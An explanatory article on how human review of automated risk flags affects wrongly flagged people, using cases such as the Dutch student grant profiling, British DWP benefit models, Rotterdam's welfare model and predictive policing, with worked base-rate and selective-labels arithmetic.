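# What human review of automated flags does to the people who are flagged

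## Automated flags and the people who check them

Many organisations use software to search a large population for the few people who may have broken a rule, and employ staff to check whoever the software picks out. Benefit agencies look for improper claims in this way, police forces for wanted faces, message services for illegal images, and AI companies for conversations that suggest someone may be planning harm. The automated stage, or *filter*, puts a *flag* on each person, record, image or message it selects for checking, and nobody checks the rest. The *reviewer* is the person who examines a flagged case and can either *uphold* the flag, which lets it lead to further action, or *clear* it as wrong, which ends the matter.

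Filters make mistakes. A *false flag* (a false positive, in statistics) is a flag on someone who has not done, or is not, what the filter is meant to detect. Organisations usually assure these people that a human will review the case before anything serious happens. How much that assurance is worth depends a good deal on when the reviewer looks at the case and what they look at.

### One student's case, stage by stage

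The Dutch student grant checks show the whole sequence clearly, partly because the filter was simple. Students in the Netherlands receive a larger grant if they live away from their parents. In 2024, vocational students living away from home received about 297 euros a month, compared with 91 for those living at home. Some students registered at addresses where they did not live to get the larger grant. From 2012 to 2023, the Education Executive Agency (DUO in Dutch) scored everyone who received the larger grant for the risk of this. One of them was Maureen, the pseudonym of a former hospitality student whose story appears in Amnesty International's briefing *Profiled Without Protection* (2024).

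DUO's rule selected students by their type of education, their age, and the distance between their registered address and their parents' address. None of these is evidence of where a particular student lives. This is typical of risk profiling, in which an authority selects people for investigation because they share characteristics with a group, without any concrete sign that they have broken a rule.

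A formula turned the data into a score between 0 and 180. Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm*, reproduce the points table. A student aged 21 or 22 who lived two to five kilometres from the parents started with 65 points. DUO multiplied the figure by 1.2 for the lower levels of vocational education, by 1.1 for the higher vocational levels and by 0.8 for university, which gives 78, 72 and 52 points. (A further factor, tied to the student's age on first registering away from home, could add some more.)

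DUO classed students who scored 60 points or more as "high risk", so two 21-year-olds who lived on the same street, equally far from their parents, could fall on opposite sides of this threshold because one of them went to university. In practice, students who scored below 60 could also be selected for a visit, because staff concentrated on the top three risk categories, and the third went down to 40 points.

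Between 2017 and 2021, Rotterdam officials ranked every benefit recipient in the city by risk score and referred the top 10 percent for investigation, according to the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports. A threshold like this flags the same share of people whether fraud is common or rare.

Crossing the threshold triggers the flag before anyone has decided anything about the person. Similarly, Lighthouse Reports explains that an application flagged by Amsterdam's welfare model did not fail automatically, but the flag allowed investigators to ask for bank statements, summon the applicant to a meeting or visit their home.

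DUO caseworkers first went through the list by hand at their desks and gathered more information, some of it from the internet, as journalists reported in Erasmus Magazine's *DUO fraud investigators mostly catch students with migration background*. Living in student housing counted against a home visit, as did online evidence that two people at one address were a couple. Living with a relative made a visit more likely, and Maureen was registered at her grandmother's home in Rotterdam.

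The caseworkers could have ended the matter there, but they sent the case on for further inquiry, an attempt to gather new facts about the person. This is an example of *escalation*, in which an organisation examines a flagged case more deeply, keeps it longer or passes it to another body. In November 2021 outside controllers working for DUO made several unannounced visits, until the grandmother, who felt under pressure, let them in. The controllers found few of Maureen's belongings. She was five days away from a five-month internship in Curaçao, had packed her clothes and laptop, and was staying with her mother, who was going to take her to the airport.

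DUO concluded that she did not live with her grandmother, withdrew the larger grant and claimed back 3,500 euros. No caseworker or controller had spoken to her, and the standard procedure of the time gave students no chance to explain themselves before the decision. DUO's decision was an *adverse action*, which means anything an organisation does to a person because of a flag. The term covers stopped payments, arrests, bans, reports to the police and home visits. The adverse action against Maureen therefore began when the controllers came to the door, some time before she lost any money.

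As a last step, students could object to DUO within six weeks and then go to court. Maureen objected, DUO stood by its decision, and her court case was still pending when Amnesty International published its briefing in November 2024. That month the education minister announced that the government would reverse every decision based on the risk profile, which it had by then acknowledged to be discriminatory, and compensate the students. Every individual check completed in Maureen's case had gone against her, and the promise of repayment resulted from press reports, outside research and a political decision.

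### Three jobs called human review

Several people examined that case after the software scored it: the caseworkers who picked it from the list, the controllers, the staff who withdrew the grant, and those who rejected the objection. An agency could truthfully call any of them its human review, but they did different jobs, and each affects a wrongly flagged person differently.

One job is to check whether the flag is correct before anything happens to the person. DUO's caseworkers did this at their desks, and a content moderator does it when looking at a picture that software has marked as harmful. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) treats the period before an output takes effect as the one in which oversight can matter most. When this check works, a wrongly flagged person loses nothing and may never hear of the flag.

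A reviewer at a desk works from records, usually cannot ask the person anything, and may be looking at the same facts that set off the flag. Considering a fact again does not provide a second piece of evidence. DUO's criteria for choosing whom to visit, for example, included living close to one's parents, which the score had already counted.

In an investigation, controllers at the door check whether the student lives at the address, rather than whether the score was sound. They can learn things that no register holds, and a bed, some textbooks and a full wardrobe may clear a student whose file looked bad. But the visit is intrusive. Amnesty International reports that controllers could ask to see inside cupboards, and to see clothing, toiletries and even medication, and could question the neighbours if nobody answered the door. Students without a flag rarely had to go through any of this.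 An investigation that goes wrong also leaves a wrongly flagged person worse off than no investigation would have, because their file now contains a report as well as a score.

In reconsideration, somebody looks at a decision again because the person has complained. For a student who had been out when the controllers visited, this was the first time anyone at DUO heard her side. Reconsideration can restore a grant and return money, but it cannot undo a home visit or the months of waiting, during which Maureen overdrew a credit card and had to borrow.

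It also reaches only people who complain in time. Karima, a medical student in the same briefing, had forgotten to update her address in one of two registration systems. DUO took the mismatch to mean she was not living where she said she was. She missed the six-week limit for objecting, and DUO told her it could no longer correct the mistake.

The timing of a review can matter as much as its quality. The EDPS gives the example of a system that picks out suspects for arrest and search. Officers may assess a suspect carefully afterwards and correctly let the person go, but the person has already been arrested.

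### Why organisations add a reviewer

The obvious reason for having people check automated flags is accuracy. Michigan's unemployment agency once ran a system called MIDAS that flagged people for fraud and sent them automated questionnaires, often to mailboxes they did not check. If they did not reply, it charged them and began to take money from their wages and tax refunds, with no person involved at any stage. After a lawsuit, the state agreed to involve a person in every finding of fraud.

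Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, use that episode to illustrate error correction, where the software has got a fact wrong. They distinguish this from correcting a result that is sound in general but wrong for one person's circumstances, and from correcting one that is statistically accurate but reproduces a bias that society wants to eliminate. A reviewer who is good at spotting a wrong postcode may not notice that a rule affects vocational students more harshly than others.

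Accuracy is one of nine roles that the three legal scholars identify, and dignity is another. The strong form of the dignity argument is that a machine that makes an important decision about someone reduces that person to data, while a human decision-maker shows respect simply by being human. The weaker form is that people need a chance to explain themselves and argue back, which a reviewer can provide. This seems easier to defend, and it implies that a reviewer who never hears from the flagged person does little for that person's dignity.

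Organisations also want someone to answer for the decision. A caseworker can give reasons, and a court or a manager can hold the caseworker responsible. Crootof and colleagues mention a more cynical version, in which the human is there to take the blame in place of the organisation or the software's developer. Whatever the motive, having staff involved helps an organisation under criticism. When Amnesty International sent the Dutch education ministry a draft of its findings, the ministry stressed that the algorithm had never itself decided whether a student was abusing the grant. This was true, since caseworkers made those decisions, but their involvement did not help Maureen.

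Finally, the law may require a reviewer, or treat a decision differently because there is one. In Britain, for instance, special safeguards apply to important decisions made with "no meaningful human involvement", according to *Automated decision-making, including profiling*, guidance from the ICO, the country's data protection regulator. *Humans in the lead* (LOTI and Shoosmiths, 2026) adds that the review must be more than token.

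These reasons can call for different people doing different work. A reviewer who is there to catch errors needs time and independent information, one who is there to take responsibility needs authority, and one who is there to satisfy a rule may only need to be present. As Crootof and colleagues complain, policymakers rarely say which reason they have in mind, and unless they do, nobody can judge whether the reviewer is succeeding.

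### What a flagged person needs to know

Human review may not protect someone whom the filter has flagged wrongly. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, surveyed 41 policies from around the world and found that they rested on the unexamined assumption that people can oversee algorithms effectively. One reason to doubt this is *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Even diligent reviewers acting in good faith can show this bias, because they may believe that the software has detected a pattern too complicated for a person to see, or may fear the consequences of wrongly overruling it. The EDPS points out that if reviewers accept a result mainly because a machine produced it, the process is in effect automated, even if a person signs the letter.

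The proportion of false flags a reviewer receives depends heavily on the *base rate*, the share of the whole screened population that really has what the filter looks for. Suppose an agency screens 10,000 people and 100 of them are cheating, a base rate of 1 percent. Its filter catches 90 of the cheats and wrongly flags 5 percent of the 9,900 honest people, or 495. The reviewer receives 585 flagged cases, and about 85 percent of them are false flags. A stricter threshold would reduce the number of flagged cases but usually let more of the cheats through.

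The filter also limits what the agency can learn about its own mistakes. *Selective checking* means that the agency checks only the flagged cases, so it never learns the truth about everyone else. Even partial checking leaves large gaps. Holstege and colleagues audited DUO's rule using a population of 298,882 students, but only the 3,179 whom DUO had reviewed by hand had records showing whether the grant had been properly paid. Those records were also DUO's own conclusions, so a student in Maureen's position would appear in such data as a correct flag.

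One remedy is to drop the filter and check people at random, or check everyone. A Dutch state commission on discrimination has recommended this to the government, according to *State Commission*, an article in Cursor, the magazine of Eindhoven University of Technology. DUO is nevertheless working on a new detection system, which the education minister has said will be independently reviewed in advance.

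Human review may also deepen the surveillance of the person it is supposed to protect. Software that scores a postcode uses very little information about anyone, but the people who follow up the score may learn a great deal and reveal some of it to others. Erasmus Magazine describes the case of Zahra, a student who had moved in with her elder brother, which DUO found suspicious. Investigators questioned neighbours near her mother's home, who said truthfully that they still saw her there. By her account, the investigators then went to the local authority where she had a student job and asked about her address, and her manager withdrew the offer of a contract. She later won in court because one of the investigators had been a trainee on a work placement.

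## What the filter settles before anyone reviews a case

Four quantities determine how many innocent people an organisation acts against, and reviewers control only one of them. ("Innocent" here just means that a person does not have whatever the filter looks for.) The number is

*N* × (1 − *b*) × *f* × *u*

where *N* is the number of people the organisation screens, *b* is the base rate, *f* is the share of innocent people whom the filter flags (the false-flag rate), and *u* is the share of false flags that reviewers uphold.

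Suppose an agency screens 100,000 people and 1 percent of them are breaking a rule. Its filter flags 80 percent of the rule-breakers and 2 percent of everyone else. Reviewers then uphold 90 percent of the correct flags and 20 percent of the false ones.

| | Breaking the rule | Innocent |
|---|---|---|
| Screened | 1,000 | 99,000 |
| Flagged | 800 | 1,980 |
| Upheld | 720 | 396 |

These reviewers clear 1,584 of the 1,980 innocent people on the list, or four out of five. The 396 they don't clear still make up about 35 percent of the 1,116 upheld cases. Staff have also examined all 1,980 innocent people, including those they cleared.

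If only 0.1 percent of people were breaking the rule, reviewers working with the same filter would uphold 72 correct flags and about 400 wrong ones. About 85 percent of upheld cases would be wrong, even though the filter and the reviewers were as accurate as before.

Odds make it easier to compare the effects of the filter and the reviewers. Before any screening, the odds that a person is breaking the rule are 1 to 99. The filter is 40 times as likely to flag a rule-breaker as an innocent person (80 percent against 2 percent), which multiplies the odds by 40. Reviewers are 4.5 times as likely to uphold a correct flag as a false one, which multiplies the odds by another 4.5. The odds that an upheld flag is correct are therefore 180 to 99, the same ratio as 720 to 396. To bring the share of upheld cases that are wrong down to 5 percent, these reviewers would have to uphold fewer than 2 percent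 of the false flags while still upholding 90 percent of the correct ones.

Without a reviewer, *u* is 1 and every false flag becomes a wrong outcome. This happened with Michigan's MIDAS system, which accused more than 40,000 people in two years. *Code and Consequences* (Gilman, 2026) reports that an audit later found 93 percent of the accusations were wrong. Reviewers like those in the example would have spared most of the people wrongly accused, which is a strong argument for having reviewers. But about three quarters of the accusations they upheld would still have been wrong, because so few of the original accusations were correct.

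Halving either the false-flag rate or the share of false flags that reviewers uphold would cut wrong outcomes from 396 to 198, because the number of wrong outcomes is proportional to both. Only halving the false-flag rate would also reduce the number of innocent people whom staff examine, from 1,980 to 990.

How much this matters depends on what happens to people while their cases wait. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses a machine-learning model to score requests for advances, which are early payments to people who have just claimed Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit. Requests that score above a threshold go to a caseworker, and DWP pauses the payment until the caseworker responds, according to the National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025). The pause starts with the flag, so even a perfect reviewer cannot prevent it.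 Its effect was usually mild, with a median delay of one day compared with requests that DWP approved automatically. The check was much worse for the Dutch students whom controllers visited at home.

Reviewers can remove people from the flagged group but cannot add anyone to it, so they never see the 200 rule-breakers the filter missed. They also clear 80 rule-breakers by mistake, so 280 escape in total. Only a looser filter could catch the 200, but it would also produce more false flags.

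### When the reviewer reads the same file

Testing reviewers on ordinary files is likely to underestimate *u*, because the records that lead the software to flag innocent people will often look suspicious to a reviewer too. A reviewer who misjudges 20 percent of the innocent people in ordinary files might misjudge 60 percent of those who were falsely flagged. In the example, that would mean 1,188 wrong outcomes instead of 396, and 62 percent of upheld cases would be wrong. If the reviewer only repeats the filter's test on the same data, *u* approaches 1.

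Suppose a clerk mistypes a claimant's wages, and the filter flags the claim because the figure looks odd. A reviewer who reads only the typed figure will find it odd too, but the same reviewer could see the mistake at once by opening the payslip.

DWP removes the risk score from flagged advance requests and mixes the high-risk requests with others from a control group. Caseworkers do not know whether the model generated a referral. This is a sensible defence against automation bias, since nobody can defer to a score they cannot see, but it does not give caseworkers any new facts. Those have to come from the claimant, who must find and send additional evidence, or from DWP's other records. NAO notes that DWP's computer systems do not let staff see everything the department holds about a claimant. NAO is concerned that this lets wrong payments through, but it could also hide a record that would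 clear someone.

### Groups that the filter flags more often

If a filter wrongly flags one group twice as often as another, and reviewers uphold the same share of false flags in both, the organisation will wrongly act against the group flagged more often at twice the rate. For example, if each group has 10,000 innocent people, and the filter flags 2 percent of them in the first group and 4 percent in the second, it wrongly flags 200 and 400 people. Reviewers who uphold 20 percent of these false flags will uphold 40 in the first group and 80 in the second. If the reviewers improve and uphold only 10 percent, the numbers fall to 20 and 40. Fewer people are harmed, but an innocent person in the second group still faces twice the risk.

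To cancel out this twofold difference, reviewers would have to uphold false flags from the second group half as often as those from the first. That is hard for someone who handles one case at a time, because a reviewer can't tell from a single case that its group is over-represented among the flags. Reviewers may also share the filter's bias. If they upheld 30 percent of the false flags in the second group and 20 percent in the first, the twofold difference would become threefold.

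A group can also receive more flags because more of its members break the rule, so the number of flags alone does not prove that the filter is unfair. DWP's test for the advances model tries to allow for this by comparing, for each group, the share of requests that the model marked as high risk with the share of those high-risk requests that caseworkers then confirmed as fraudulent. DWP regards the result as good when the two shares are consistent. For 2024–25, the test showed that the model was referring too many requests from people aged 45 and over and from people who were not UK nationals.

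DWP had reported a year earlier that a similar analysis raised no immediate concerns about discrimination, but it did not publish the details because it thought doing so would make the model less effective against fraud. Even the published version covers only age, one of the nine characteristics that British equality law protects. DWP analyses a characteristic only when it has data on at least 70 percent of people, and too few claimants had answered its optional equality questionnaire. These results therefore don't show whether the model over-refers disabled people, for instance.

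For the groups it did identify, DWP answered that caseworkers approve legitimate requests after review. This is a fair point about who eventually gets the money, but everyone the model refers has to provide extra evidence, and people in the over-referred groups have to do so more often. DWP concluded that it was still reasonable and proportionate to keep using the model, and said it would try to improve the model.

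### Thresholds set by staff capacity

In the worked example, the false-flag rate is a fixed property of the software. In practice, organisations often decide how many cases their staff can handle and then set the filter to flag that many.

British housing benefit, which helps people on low incomes pay their rent, is a clear example. Local councils run it and the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) oversees it. DWP's *Housing Benefit Award Accuracy Initiative re-launch* (2020), a circular to councils, explained that the department would score every claim for the likelihood of a change in circumstances and mark the 400,000 highest-scoring claims in the country. DWP had money for up to 200,000 full reviews over six months, at £21.43 each, its estimated cost for 57 minutes of work. Each council was to review half of its marked claims. A council with fewer marked claims than funded reviews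 was to continue with the next highest-scoring claims.

"High risk" therefore meant a place in a ranking, as it did with Rotterdam's top 10 percent, and the budget determined how far down the ranking the reviews went. Each extra review reaches someone lower on the list, where false flags are more common, even though reviewing more cases sounds like more oversight. In DWP's pilot with 16 councils in 2019, 64 percent of reviews of high-risk cases led to a change in the person's benefit, compared with 22 percent for medium-risk cases.

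Some quotas were even more explicit. Big Brother Watch, a British privacy campaign group, reported that more than 50 councils were using a different set of tools to score benefit claimants for fraud risk. It also reported that DWP had set targets for them, with 25 percent of claims to be rated medium risk and 20 percent high risk.

The housing benefit reviews did much worse in use than in the pilot. Big Brother Watch's *DWP algorithm mistakenly flags 200,000 people for possible fraud and error* (2024), which uses data the group obtained from DWP, reports that after three years only about one in three of the people councils reviewed were receiving the wrong amount. About 200,000 people had been reviewed although their benefit was correct, and the group put the cost of these checks at £4.4 million. It also wrote that hundreds of thousands of innocent people go through reviews every year, but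 200,000 looks like the total for all three years, because £4.4 million pays for about 205,000 reviews at £21.43 each.

Several things could explain the fall from about two in three to one in three. A national programme with a quota to fill may reach further down the list than a pilot, and the score took no account of whether a council had recently reviewed the same person. Housing type also strongly affected the score. *Housing Benefit Award Accuracy Initiative*, DWP's answers to councils' questions, explains that people in supported accommodation scored highly because their claims were two to three times more likely to end and the sums were large. Many councils already had arrangements for hearing about changes in this kind of housing, and DWP eventually let them leave these cases out if the arrangements were sound. This helped residents of supported accommodation more than careful review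 could have, because councils that left their cases out did not have to examine them at all.

The figure of one in three needs careful reading because the score predicts that a claim will change, not that it was overpaid, as DWP's *Housing Benefit Award Accuracy Initiative for the financial year ending March 2025* (2024) makes clear. Some of the people correctly flagged may have been receiving too little, and they would have benefited from the review.

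On the other hand, councils could record a review as successful, with a decrease in benefit, if the person did not respond and the council then ended the claim. A tenant whose benefit was correct but who missed a letter could therefore count as a correct flag. Test Valley Borough Council, for example, tells claimants in *The Housing Benefit Award Accuracy* that it will suspend a claim if the person does not complete the review within a month. The true share of false flags may have been higher than two in three.

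In the formula, the 200,000 are also the false flags that reviewers cleared. Councils had to look for fresh evidence, including from the claimant, which gave them a reasonable chance of seeing that nothing was wrong. Any false flags they upheld are among the remaining third, which are recorded as successful reviews. *Local authority agrees to pay £19k in housing benefit*, by Cornerstone Barristers, describes a council that conceded its decision was unlawful and awarded more than £19,000 in backdated benefit after the claimant began a legal challenge. The barristers suspected that the DWP scoring had led to the case but did not establish this.

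### A risky person or a specific problem

The housing benefit programme flagged claims by data matching as well as by risk score, and the difference matters a good deal to a claimant who has done nothing wrong. A risk score marks a claim as likely to contain some problem without identifying one, while a data match identifies a specific discrepancy, such as earnings that differ between the council's records and the tax authority's.

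A risk score is hard to disprove. In related modelling, DWP used claimants' age, gender and number of dependants, among other things, to estimate how much benefit each council should be able to cut. A claimant can hardly send in a document to show that these are wrong. The reviewer can't see from such a score which part of the claim to check, so they go through all of it. When a claim is flagged for a specific discrepancy, the claimant and the reviewer both know what question to settle, and the reviewer has an obvious point to stop once the claimant has answered it.

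Specific flags can also be more accurate. In 2019 DWP paid for reviews of self-employed people whose declared earnings had not changed for more than 12 months, and 75 percent of the reviews led to a change in benefit. This crude rule, which used no machine learning, did slightly better than the risk score did on high-risk cases in the pilot. But the two figures come from different groups of claimants, and self-employed earnings fluctuate more than most, so they do not prove that specific flags are better in general. Specific flags were also not always quicker to check. DWP allowed 82 minutes for each of these reviews, including time to recover overpayments.

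*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) compares the two kinds of flag in a simulation. SNAP is the American programme that helps poor households buy food. From October 2027, states will have to pay part of its cost if their payment errors, which include underpayments, reach 6 percent of the benefits they issue. Many states are therefore interested in having experienced staff check cases before any money goes out, but they do not have enough staff to check them all.

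In the first method, a statistical model ranks cases by the likelihood of an error, using facts such as household size, income and housing costs. Reviewers work down the ranking and search the same parts of each file, spending 10 minutes on each part. In the simulation, they have a 50 percent chance of finding and correcting the errors in that part.

In the second method, a language model compares the documents, the caseworker's entries and the calculations, and flags a specific mismatch, such as wages that differ from a payslip. The reviewer spends 5 minutes on each flag. In a combined method, the reviewer checks all the AI flags first, starting with the riskiest cases, and then searches the unflagged cases.

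The study simulated its flags without having an AI system read any case files. Chohlas-Wood took errors that government auditors had recorded in real SNAP cases, gave each detectable error an 80 percent chance of producing a flag, and added enough false flags that 80 percent of all flags were correct. That 80 percent precision is an assumption, as is the 80 percent chance that a reviewer who checks a correct flag gets the error corrected.

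Under these assumptions, the combined method did best. Of the 27 jurisdictions that started at or above the 6 percent line, it brought 26 below the line, compared with 25 for risk scores alone and 19 for AI flags alone. Where risk scores alone and the combined method could both reach the target, risk scores alone typically took about seven times as much staff time. Chohlas-Wood acknowledges that part of this gap comes directly from the assumption that checking a flag is faster and more successful than searching a file. But the combined method still took less staff time in most jurisdictions when the study varied the review times, the success rates and the quality of the risk scores.

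Reviewers spend about 8 minutes for each error they correct when 80 percent of the flags are right. They would spend about 19 minutes if only a third of the flags were right, as in the British housing benefit reviews.

The simulation also shows which cases never reach a reviewer. An AI system that reads the file can detect a mistyped wage, but not a job the applicant never mentioned. In California, AI flags alone quickly brought the error rate below 6 percent. In Massachusetts, the rate was still above 6 percent after the AI had flagged every error it could detect, and only a search of other files could lower it further.

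In the study's simulation, a false flag takes up five minutes of the reviewer's time and never leads to a wrong cut in benefit, so *u* is in effect zero. Chohlas-Wood points out that real flags could slow down approvals or lead to burdensome requests for documents, especially when the flags are wrong, and that the simulation does not measure this. The study is good evidence that naming a problem could save staff time if the flags are as accurate as it assumes, but it does not show how often wrong flags would harm applicants.

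### The case for filtering

An agency may still be right to filter. In the worked example, the filter spares 98 percent of innocent people from review. If the agency checked everyone instead, staff would examine all 99,000 innocent people, and reviewers make mistakes about people without flags too. Checking everyone would produce fewer wrong outcomes than the filtered system's 396 only if reviewers misjudged fewer than 0.4 percent of innocent people, and few organisations could be confident of that.

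Choosing people at random would be fairer in that everyone would run the same risk of a check. But a random group of 2,780 people, the number the filter flags, would contain only about 28 rule-breakers instead of 800. Officials' hunches may do better or worse than chance, and it is hard to tell which because a hunch leaves no formula to audit. By contrast, researchers could reconstruct the points table that DUO used for students and show exactly how it worked.

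Universal Credit advances show why an agency might want a filter. DWP paid 1.4 million advances to new claimants in 2024–25, according to its own fairness assessment, *Universal Credit Advances Model*. Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?* reports that over three years caseworkers rejected only about 7,000 requests that the model had marked as high risk. Asking everyone for extra evidence would have delayed many people who needed money quickly, to find a small number of bad requests.

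The argument depends on the filter being better than chance. DWP found that the advances model was about three times as effective as a random control group at identifying the risk of fraud, which is a much smaller improvement than the one in the worked example.

The advantage is not obvious in another DWP programme, Targeted Case Review. Staff re-examine existing Universal Credit claims, most of them picked out by simple rules as likely to contain errors. In 2024–25 they found that 20 percent of the claims they reviewed were incorrect, while the department's separate check of a random sample found errors in 24 percent. On the face of it, choosing claims at random would have found errors at a higher rate.

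DWP told NAO that the comparison is limited because the two exercises have different aims and methods. The random sample counts any error of 10p or more, whereas Targeted Case Review looks for larger sums. That is a reasonable objection, and the programme may well be finding the more expensive errors, although four out of five of the claims it reviewed were correct. But the same differences mean that nobody can use these figures to show that the selection works. To show that, DWP would need to review a random group by the same rules at the same time, as it does for advances.

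DWP has largely stopped selecting which housing benefit claims to review. Working-age claimants have been moving to Universal Credit, and most of those who remain are pensioners. Under DWP's *Housing Benefit Award Accuracy Initiative for the financial year ending March 2026* (2025), councils had to review every standard pension-age claim except for one small category. This came to 368,104 reviews and cost about £9.7 million. Councils still received the risk scores but no longer had to follow them, and could use local knowledge to decide whom to review first. DWP kept the arrangement for the following year, with about £10.3 million, in *Housing Benefit Award Accuracy initiative for the financial year ending March 2027* (2026).

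A pensioner whose claim is correct is more likely to face a review under this system than under the old one, and can still lose benefit by failing to return a form. But being chosen carries less stigma. Test Valley Borough Council assures claimants that selection "does not mean that you are suspected" of hiding a change, and claimants can believe this more easily when the council is writing to everyone.

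## How checking only flagged people distorts the evidence

An agency that checks only flagged people has no results for anyone else, so it can draw false conclusions about its filter and about whole groups of people.

In the earlier worked example, the filter flagged 800 rule-breakers and missed 200. Careful staff could count the 800, but the agency's files would look the same if the filter had missed 2,000 rule-breakers, or none. Complaints don't reveal the missed cases either, because people who get away with breaking a rule have no reason to complain.

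The *hit rate* is the share of flagged people who are breaking the rule, which was 29 percent in that example. It covers only flagged people, so it can't prove that the filter works, though it can seem to. If 29 percent of people without flags were also breaking the rule, the agency would do just as well by choosing people at random.

Researchers call this the *selective labels problem*. A label is the recorded answer for a case, such as "fraud" or "no fraud". Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017) coined the term in *The Selective Labels Problem*. Their main example is bail, where a court learns whether a defendant will return for trial only if the judge releases that person. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) describes a small-loans company with the same problem. The company had repayment records for applicants its loan officers had approved,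 but could not know whether those they rejected would have repaid.

Courts learn whether defendants will comply with bail only by releasing them, and lenders learn whether borrowers will repay only by lending to them. The mistakes that stay hidden are therefore wrongful detentions and loan refusals, which harm defendants and borrowers. In contrast, an agency that checks only the people it flags for fraud can discover whom it flagged wrongly, at least if its reviewers are good, but not the fraud it missed.

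In medicine the same problem is called *verification bias*, and Begg and Greenes published a statistical correction for it in 1983. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) illustrates the bias with 500 imaginary patients who have a scan for cancer. The scan looks abnormal in 100 of them. Of those 100, 75 have a biopsy, and the biopsies find cancer in 50. Of the 400 patients with normal scans, only 40 have a biopsy, and the biopsies find cancer in 5.

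Among patients who had a biopsy, the scan detected 50 of 55 cancers, or 91 percent. The 5 it missed were among 40 biopsied patients with normal scans. At that rate, 50 of all 400 patients with normal scans would have cancer. Correcting for the patients who had no biopsy lowers the scan's detection rate to about 57 percent. This correction is possible because some patients with normal scans had a biopsy. An agency that never checks people without a flag can't make it, because it has no comparable group.

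### When past results decide the next checks

Suppose two districts of the same size both have a fraud rate of 5 percent. An agency sends 800 of its 1,000 checks to the first district, perhaps because of an old reputation, and 200 to the second. Inspectors pick people at random within each district and find 40 cases in the first and 10 in the second.

The first district now has 80 percent of the known fraud. If the agency divides next year's checks according to where it found cases, the first district will get 800 checks again and inspectors will find about 40 cases again. Each year's results will seem to justify the split that produced them. An innocent person in the first district is four times as likely to face a check as one in the second.

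If the agency sends every check to the "worst" district instead, inspectors will find about 50 cases there and none in the second district, because they never check it. Anyone who reads the records later may conclude that the second district has no fraud.

Dividing the cases by the number of checks would expose the mistake, since 40 out of 800 and 10 out of 200 are both 5 percent. But some systems use only the number of cases. This argument comes largely from research on predictive policing, in which software directs patrols based on crime records.

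In *To predict and serve?* (2016), Lum and Isaac compared drug arrests in Oakland, California, with estimates of drug use from a national health survey. Two clusters of neighbourhoods had about 200 times as many drug arrests as the areas outside them, but estimated drug use was fairly even across the city. Lum and Isaac then ran the police records through the published algorithm of PredPol, a large American vendor. Patrols that followed its predictions would have targeted black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, even though estimated drug use was about the same in both groups.

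To test for feedback, the researchers assumed that police would discover 20 percent more crime wherever the algorithm sent them, and added those crimes to the records used for later predictions. The algorithm then predicted a growing share of crime in the places it had already targeted. However, The Markup (2021) points out that the study did not use any predictions PredPol had actually made for a police force. The estimates also rest on the assumption that people commit drug crimes where they live, as Lum acknowledged in HRDAG's *Predictive Policing Reinforces Police Bias* (2016).

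*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) proves mathematically how such a loop can arise. The model is an urn of red and black balls, one colour for each of two districts. Each day a police officer draws a ball, visits the district of that colour and puts the ball back. If the officer finds a crime there, the officer adds another ball of that colour to the urn.

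When both districts have the same crime rate, the long-run share of visits is random, and its average equals the starting share. An urn that starts with 80 red balls and 20 black ones will probably stay close to 80:20, however many visits the officer makes. When the rates differ even slightly, as in the paper's example of 10 percent and 11 percent, the district with more crime eventually gets all the visits.

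That last result is less alarming than it sounds because it can take an extremely long time to happen. If the rates are 10 and 11 percent and both districts start with the same number of balls, the number for the busier district would have to grow about 30-billion-fold before that district received 90 percent of the visits. Over any realistic period, the starting records would matter more than the small difference in crime.

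A system that forgets old records can go wrong much faster. Ensign and colleagues simulated this with two Oakland districts, one of which had about 30 percent more estimated drug crime than the other. Each record had a 1 percent chance of disappearing each day. Over 1,000 simulated days, the busier district's share of patrols moved towards 100 percent, although it had 57 percent of the estimated crime.

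They also propose that the system ignore a larger share of the crimes police find in districts they visit more often. In the two-district example, the agency would discard 80 percent of the 40 cases from the first district and 20 percent of the 10 from the second, leaving 8 in each. This correction works only while police still visit both districts. It also doesn't apply to crimes that residents report, because those reports don't depend on where patrols go. Including them in the model weakened the loop but did not remove it.

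Later work suggests these loops are common but not inevitable. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026) used real crime data from Baltimore and found that bias grew in most scenarios, unless changes in recorded crime shifted police attention to other neighbourhoods. PredPol was on average fairer and more accurate than the alternatives, but its bias grew faster on most measures.

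### Rotterdam's training data

Welfare agencies risk a similar loop when they train a model on their own investigations, as Rotterdam did. The city gave a machine-learning program the files of people it had already investigated, each labeled "fraud" or "no fraud". The program searched 315 characteristics for patterns that separated the two groups. The "fraud" label covered honest mistakes as well as deliberate cheating.

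Lighthouse Reports (2023) studied this model in unusual detail. After nearly two years of requests, Rotterdam released the code, its own performance evaluations and the finished model. It withheld the training data for privacy reasons and sent charts instead, but the files behind the charts accidentally contained individual records, without names. The journalists could therefore change one characteristic for everyone in the data, rerun the model and see how the scores changed.

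About half the people in the training data had a fraud label. But when Rotterdam investigated people at random, it found that about 21 percent had broken a rule. Many of the training files came from less neutral sources than random selection, such as anonymous tips and "theme" investigations, which might cover all the young men on welfare in one neighbourhood.

The data included only 52 people under 27, when a representative set would have had about 880. Yet age affected the score more than any other characteristic, and younger people scored higher. The city was in effect judging young claimants by those 52 people, some of whom investigators may have picked for special reasons.

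When the journalists changed the data to say that everyone spoke poor Dutch, the model flagged about 2.2 times as many people as when they changed it to say that everyone spoke good Dutch. They also combined several characteristics and found that the model was more than five times as likely to flag a migrant mother as a single Dutch man.

These tests show what raised a score, but not whether the higher score was wrong. Lighthouse Reports did not receive the fraud labels, so it could not compare the model's mistakes across groups. Some groups may break the rules more often, or they may only appear to because of how investigators chose which cases to check.

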